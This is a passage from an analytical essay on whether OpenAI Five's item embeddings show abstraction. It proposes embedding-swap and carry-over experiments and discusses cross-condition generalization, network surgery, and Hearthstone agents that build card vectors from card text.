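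The swap with the scroll is a necessary control. If this swap also made no difference, the agent might be ignoring the embedding, perhaps because it can rely on the number of charges alone. The test also needs many situations. For example, with the hidden state (0, 10), the swap from stick to wand raises the probability of using the stick from 5% to 12%, although the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.99. The altered agent could also play against the original. Detecting a fall in its win rate from 50% to 48% would take about 2,500 games, which is very few by OpenAI's standards.

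If the swap has almost no effect on play, the network uses the two vectors interchangeably, at least in that table. OpenAI Five may have one table for the items a hero carries and another for actions, and each would need its own swap. But a successful swap would not show that the agent can apply something new it learns about the stick to the wand, because it may have learned to use each item the same way separately.

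### Teaching the agent about one item

Testing for reuse directly requires teaching the agent something new. Suppose a change to the game makes the stick and the wand also heal nearby teammates. At first, a healthy hero next to a wounded teammate uses each item 20% of the time. The agent then trains in games that contain sticks but no wands, until it uses the stick 70% of the time in that situation. It then receives a wand, with no further training. If it uses the wand 55% of the time, 35 of the 50 percentage points gained with the stick have carried over. Experimenters should also check an item that the change didn't affect, such as Power Treads, in case the agent has started using everything more often near wounded teammates.

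If no hero has a wand, practice with the stick doesn't change the wand's row in the table, so it can affect the wand only through the layers that all the items share. Similar action embeddings can help with this. To make the stick more likely relative to attacking, training can move the hidden state along the difference between their embeddings, which is (0.5, −0.3) with the numbers above. Moving the hidden state by this amount raises the stick's lead over attacking by 0.34. It also raises the wand's lead by 0.26, about three quarters as much, and lowers the scroll's by 0.59. This resembles the example by Hinton and colleagues, in which learning about chimpanzees also affects predictions about gorillas.

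Carry-over of this kind would be the best evidence of abstraction as defined here. It would not prove that the embeddings were responsible, since the stick and the wand also have charges and other inputs in common. One could test this by repeating the experiment with the wand's embedding replaced by one that points in a different direction. A lack of carry-over would not always be a fault, because Valve often changes one item and leaves similar ones alone. An agent that applied every lesson about the stick to the wand would therefore sometimes be wrong.

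### Is an upgrade always a step in the same direction?

An agent might also represent "better version of" as a separate feature. If so, the wand's vector minus the stick's should point in the same direction as Bloodthorn's vector minus Orchid Malevolence's. Similarly, in word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman".

The similarities within pairs don't reveal whether this is so. Suppose the vectors are:

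| Item | Parallel steps | Perpendicular steps |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Stick | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Magic Wand | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Orchid Malevolence | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Bloodthorn | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 0) |

In both columns, each item has a cosine of 0.95 with its upgrade. But in the first column both steps are (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 1. In the second, the Bloodthorn's step is (1, 0, 0), so its cosine with the wand's step is 0. The five upgrades in the OpenAI Five study would give ten pairs of steps to compare.

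This test is less sensitive to arbitrary coordinates than plain cosine is. A vector added to every embedding cancels out when one subtracts, and two equal steps remain equal under any change of coordinates. (The cosine between steps that are only roughly parallel can still change.)

Parallel steps would suggest that the network represents something all the upgrades share, but the shared feature could be that heroes use them later in the game, not that they are upgrades. The step from Town Portal Scroll to Boots of Travel would help check this, because the boots also usually come later but players don't build them from the scroll. If that step points the same way as the others, timing is the likelier explanation. The test wouldn't show whether the agent uses the shared direction.

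### Training a classifier on some entities and testing it on others

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, propose a test of abstraction that applies to any category. They train a linear classifier to recognize the category in some conditions, then measure its accuracy in others, which they call cross-condition generalization performance. If the classifier still recognizes the category, they consider the category's representation abstract.

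Take four actions that either help the hero's side or harm an enemy. Magic Wand and God's Strength help, while Orchid Malevolence and Impale harm. Two are items and two are spells, and the classifier trains only on the items. Suppose the embeddings are

- Magic Wand (1, 1) and Orchid Malevolence (−1, 1)
- God's Strength (1, −1) and Impale (−1, −1)

The classifier learns that actions with a positive first number help, and it classifies both spells correctly. Suppose instead that each action has its own axis, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for the wand, (0, 1, 0, 0) for the Orchid, and so on. A classifier trained on all four can sort them perfectly by checking whether the first or the third number is 1. But one trained only on the items learns to compare the first two numbers, which are both 0 for the spells, so it does no better than chance on them.

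If an agent had 100 actions whose 128-dimensional embeddings were linearly independent, a linear classifier could perfectly fit any labels for them, even random ones. Only its accuracy on actions left out of training would be evidence that the embeddings encode what the labels describe.

Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to monkeys that had learned how to respond to four images. The rules switched between two sets, or contexts, every 50 to 70 trials without warning. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas. In one area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary classifier identified the context with about 90% accuracy after an image appeared. It did no better than chance in conditions left out of its training, so the area's information about context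 was not in a form that generalized across conditions.

They found the same contrast in a small artificial network trained to judge whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. An ordinary classifier could recover all 35 groupings of the digits from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two groupings it was trained on generalized to new digits. They also trained a network by reinforcement on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of runs, it developed an abstract representation of the context, even though the context was neither an input nor an output. So training for reward can produce abstract representations, though not reliably.

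It is less clear whether the structure affects behavior. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for the context fell by between 0.07 and 0.11. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, which was not statistically significant. This contrast suggests that the abstract form matters for performance, but the estimates for ordinary accuracy were much more uncertain, so the two measures may not really differ. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that the monkeys had met all the conditions many times. Only the classifier was tested on conditions left out of its training, and the researchers assume that its success is a good proxy for success in situations that are new to the animal.

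The same caution would apply to OpenAI Five. If a classifier trained to tell helpful items from harmful ones also worked on spells, that would show that the vectors represent helping and harming in a common way, provided that helpful and harmful effects didn't also differ in target type or timing. It would not show that the agent uses this common representation when it plays, or that it would handle a new spell sensibly. If the classifier failed on spells, that would be evidence against a common linear direction, but later layers could still compute whether an entity helps or harms.

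### New items and heroes

A lookup table has no trained vector for an item the agent has never seen. If the engineers add a row of random numbers for the new item, its cosine similarity with every old item will be close to zero, so it won't be near similar items even if the old items are well grouped. Bertram and colleagues saw this effect in *Magic* drafts, where a network with a random vector for each card did barely better than guessing on new cards.

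OpenAI Five did come to use new items, because it kept training after the engineers added them. Berner and colleagues designed surgery so that the agent would play exactly as before at first. When they gave a layer with weights W some extra inputs, they set the new weights to zero:

Ŵ = [ W 0 ]

The new inputs then had no effect until the agent learned to use them. After each surgery, the team also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours to let the optimizer's running averages settle.

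New items and actions also change the game itself, so the engineers introduced them gradually where they could. They slowly raised the share of practice games with the new feature from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They had learned to do this from buyback, an action that lets a dead hero pay gold to return at once. When they gave the agent control of buyback in one step, it used buyback worse than their script had, then began adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks.

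This process proves little about abstraction. For example, when OpenAI added the Bottle in October 2018, the network grew by only 2,304 parameters, out of nearly 157 million, so almost everything the agent had learned stayed in place. But the agent then trained through about 80,000 more versions before April 2019, which was enough time to learn about the Bottle from scratch, whether or not its resemblance to the Magic Wand helped. The change to version 7.21 came just eight days before the match against OG, but at OpenAI's average of 250 years of play a day, that would still amount to 2,000 years of practice.

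There is some evidence that the agent was robust to changes in the game. Berner and colleagues found that for some changes, including new versions of Dota 2, they could simply switch the practice games over, because the old policy played well enough to adapt smoothly. But most of a new version is the old game, and they don't report how the agent handled new items before training with them. They also mention many failed surgeries, which they reversed, so the list of successful ones makes the agent look more adaptable than it was.

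In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated part of the process by tracing which inputs interact with which parameters. When they added 12 new features per hero to the model that had played OG, they could transfer 98.68% of its parameters. This figure measures how much of the old network they could copy, not how much knowledge transferred. It would be just as high if the agent had to learn everything about the new features from scratch.

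Adding heroes gave mixed results. OpenAI reports that going from 5 heroes to 18 barely slowed training, as one would expect if learning about one hero's spells helped with another's. It then trained for several weeks with as many as 25 heroes. With the additional heroes, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players but didn't become good enough for professional play in time. OpenAI suggested several possible reasons, including a network that was too small and the difficulty of learning a hero when everyone else has mastered theirs. Measuring how much abstraction helped would require comparing how fast the agent learns a hero whose spells resemble familiar ones with how fast it learns a hero whose spells don't.

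### Agents that read the cards

An agent can have a useful vector for an entity it has never seen if it computes the vector from a description. The card game Hearthstone suits this approach because it has more than 3,000 cards, each with text explaining what it does. In *Cardsformer*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn each card's text into a vector. They trained one network on 10,000 games of random play to predict what a move would do, and a second network to choose moves by playing against itself. While training the first network, they randomized the cards' attack and health values so that it couldn't recognize each card by its numbers and ignore the text.

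They tested the agent with decks of 30 cards, some of which were new to it. Its opponents were Dynamic Lookahead, which won a Hearthstone competition for programs in 2020, and two simpler search programs. The table gives the agent's win rates over 1,000 games.

| New cards in the deck | Against Dynamic Lookahead | Against aggressive search | Against controlling search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
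| 10 | 70.7% | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 64.0% | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| 30 | 47.5% | 97.4% | 89.7% |

With a deck of only new cards, the agent won almost half its games against a strong program that could simulate every card's effects. No agent with a plain lookup table could be expected to match that. Xia and colleagues also had a version that used identity numbers, but they didn't test it on new cards because it had no vectors for them.

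The table doesn't isolate the effect of novelty because the decks also differ. Against the aggressive program, the agent did better with new cards than without. It would be fairer to compare the agent with one trained on the test decks. The researchers also limited the new cards to simple effects. The agent could predict the result of a card that deals 2 damage and restores 2 health, but not of one that copies a spell whenever a player casts it.

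*Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning for Generalization* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model to Hearthstone by training it on card descriptions and summaries of over 5,000 decks. The agent also learned to predict its own next hidden state. On five test decks, one of which had up to 50% new cards, the agent won 68% of games against the strongest search program tested. Cardsformer won 48%, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that chose moves from a written description of the game, won 12%. These figures combine familiar and new cards, so they don't show how much the agent's performance dropped on the new ones. If the language model was trained on descriptions of the new cards, those cards were new only to the policy.

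Reading card texts solves the missing-row problem because two cards with similar texts get similar vectors before the agent has played either. But much of the abstraction comes from people. Hearthstone's designers describe thousands of cards in a common vocabulary, and the language model has learned from human writing that "restore" and "heal" mean much the same. This approach shows that similar vectors can help an agent reuse what it has learned, but not that an agent can discover the similarities by playing.

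### Two uses of the word

There is a good case for calling OpenAI Five's graded similarities a simple form of abstraction. Hinton and colleagues showed that a network with overlapping patterns can generalize without first classifying two things as the same kind, and Bernardi and colleagues count clustering as one way a representation can be abstract. Almost no two items in Dota 2 are exactly equivalent, so if only exact merging counted, there would be hardly any abstraction in the game. For example, an agent that treats the stick and the wand as mostly alike understands them better than one that treats them as identical.

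On the stricter view, abstraction is something an agent does, so researchers have to show it by changing something and observing that the agent reuses what it learned. Similar vectors may have no effect on play, or may reflect two lessons that the agent learned separately. Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that they can also hide an important difference.

Either use of "abstraction" is reasonable if the writer says which one they mean. But Raiman and colleagues proposed abstraction to explain how the agent could "adapt to game states that it has never seen before". This claim is about reuse, so it needs the stricter kind of evidence. OpenAI could have begun to collect that evidence by swapping a few rows in a saved version of the agent and having the agent play a few thousand games.
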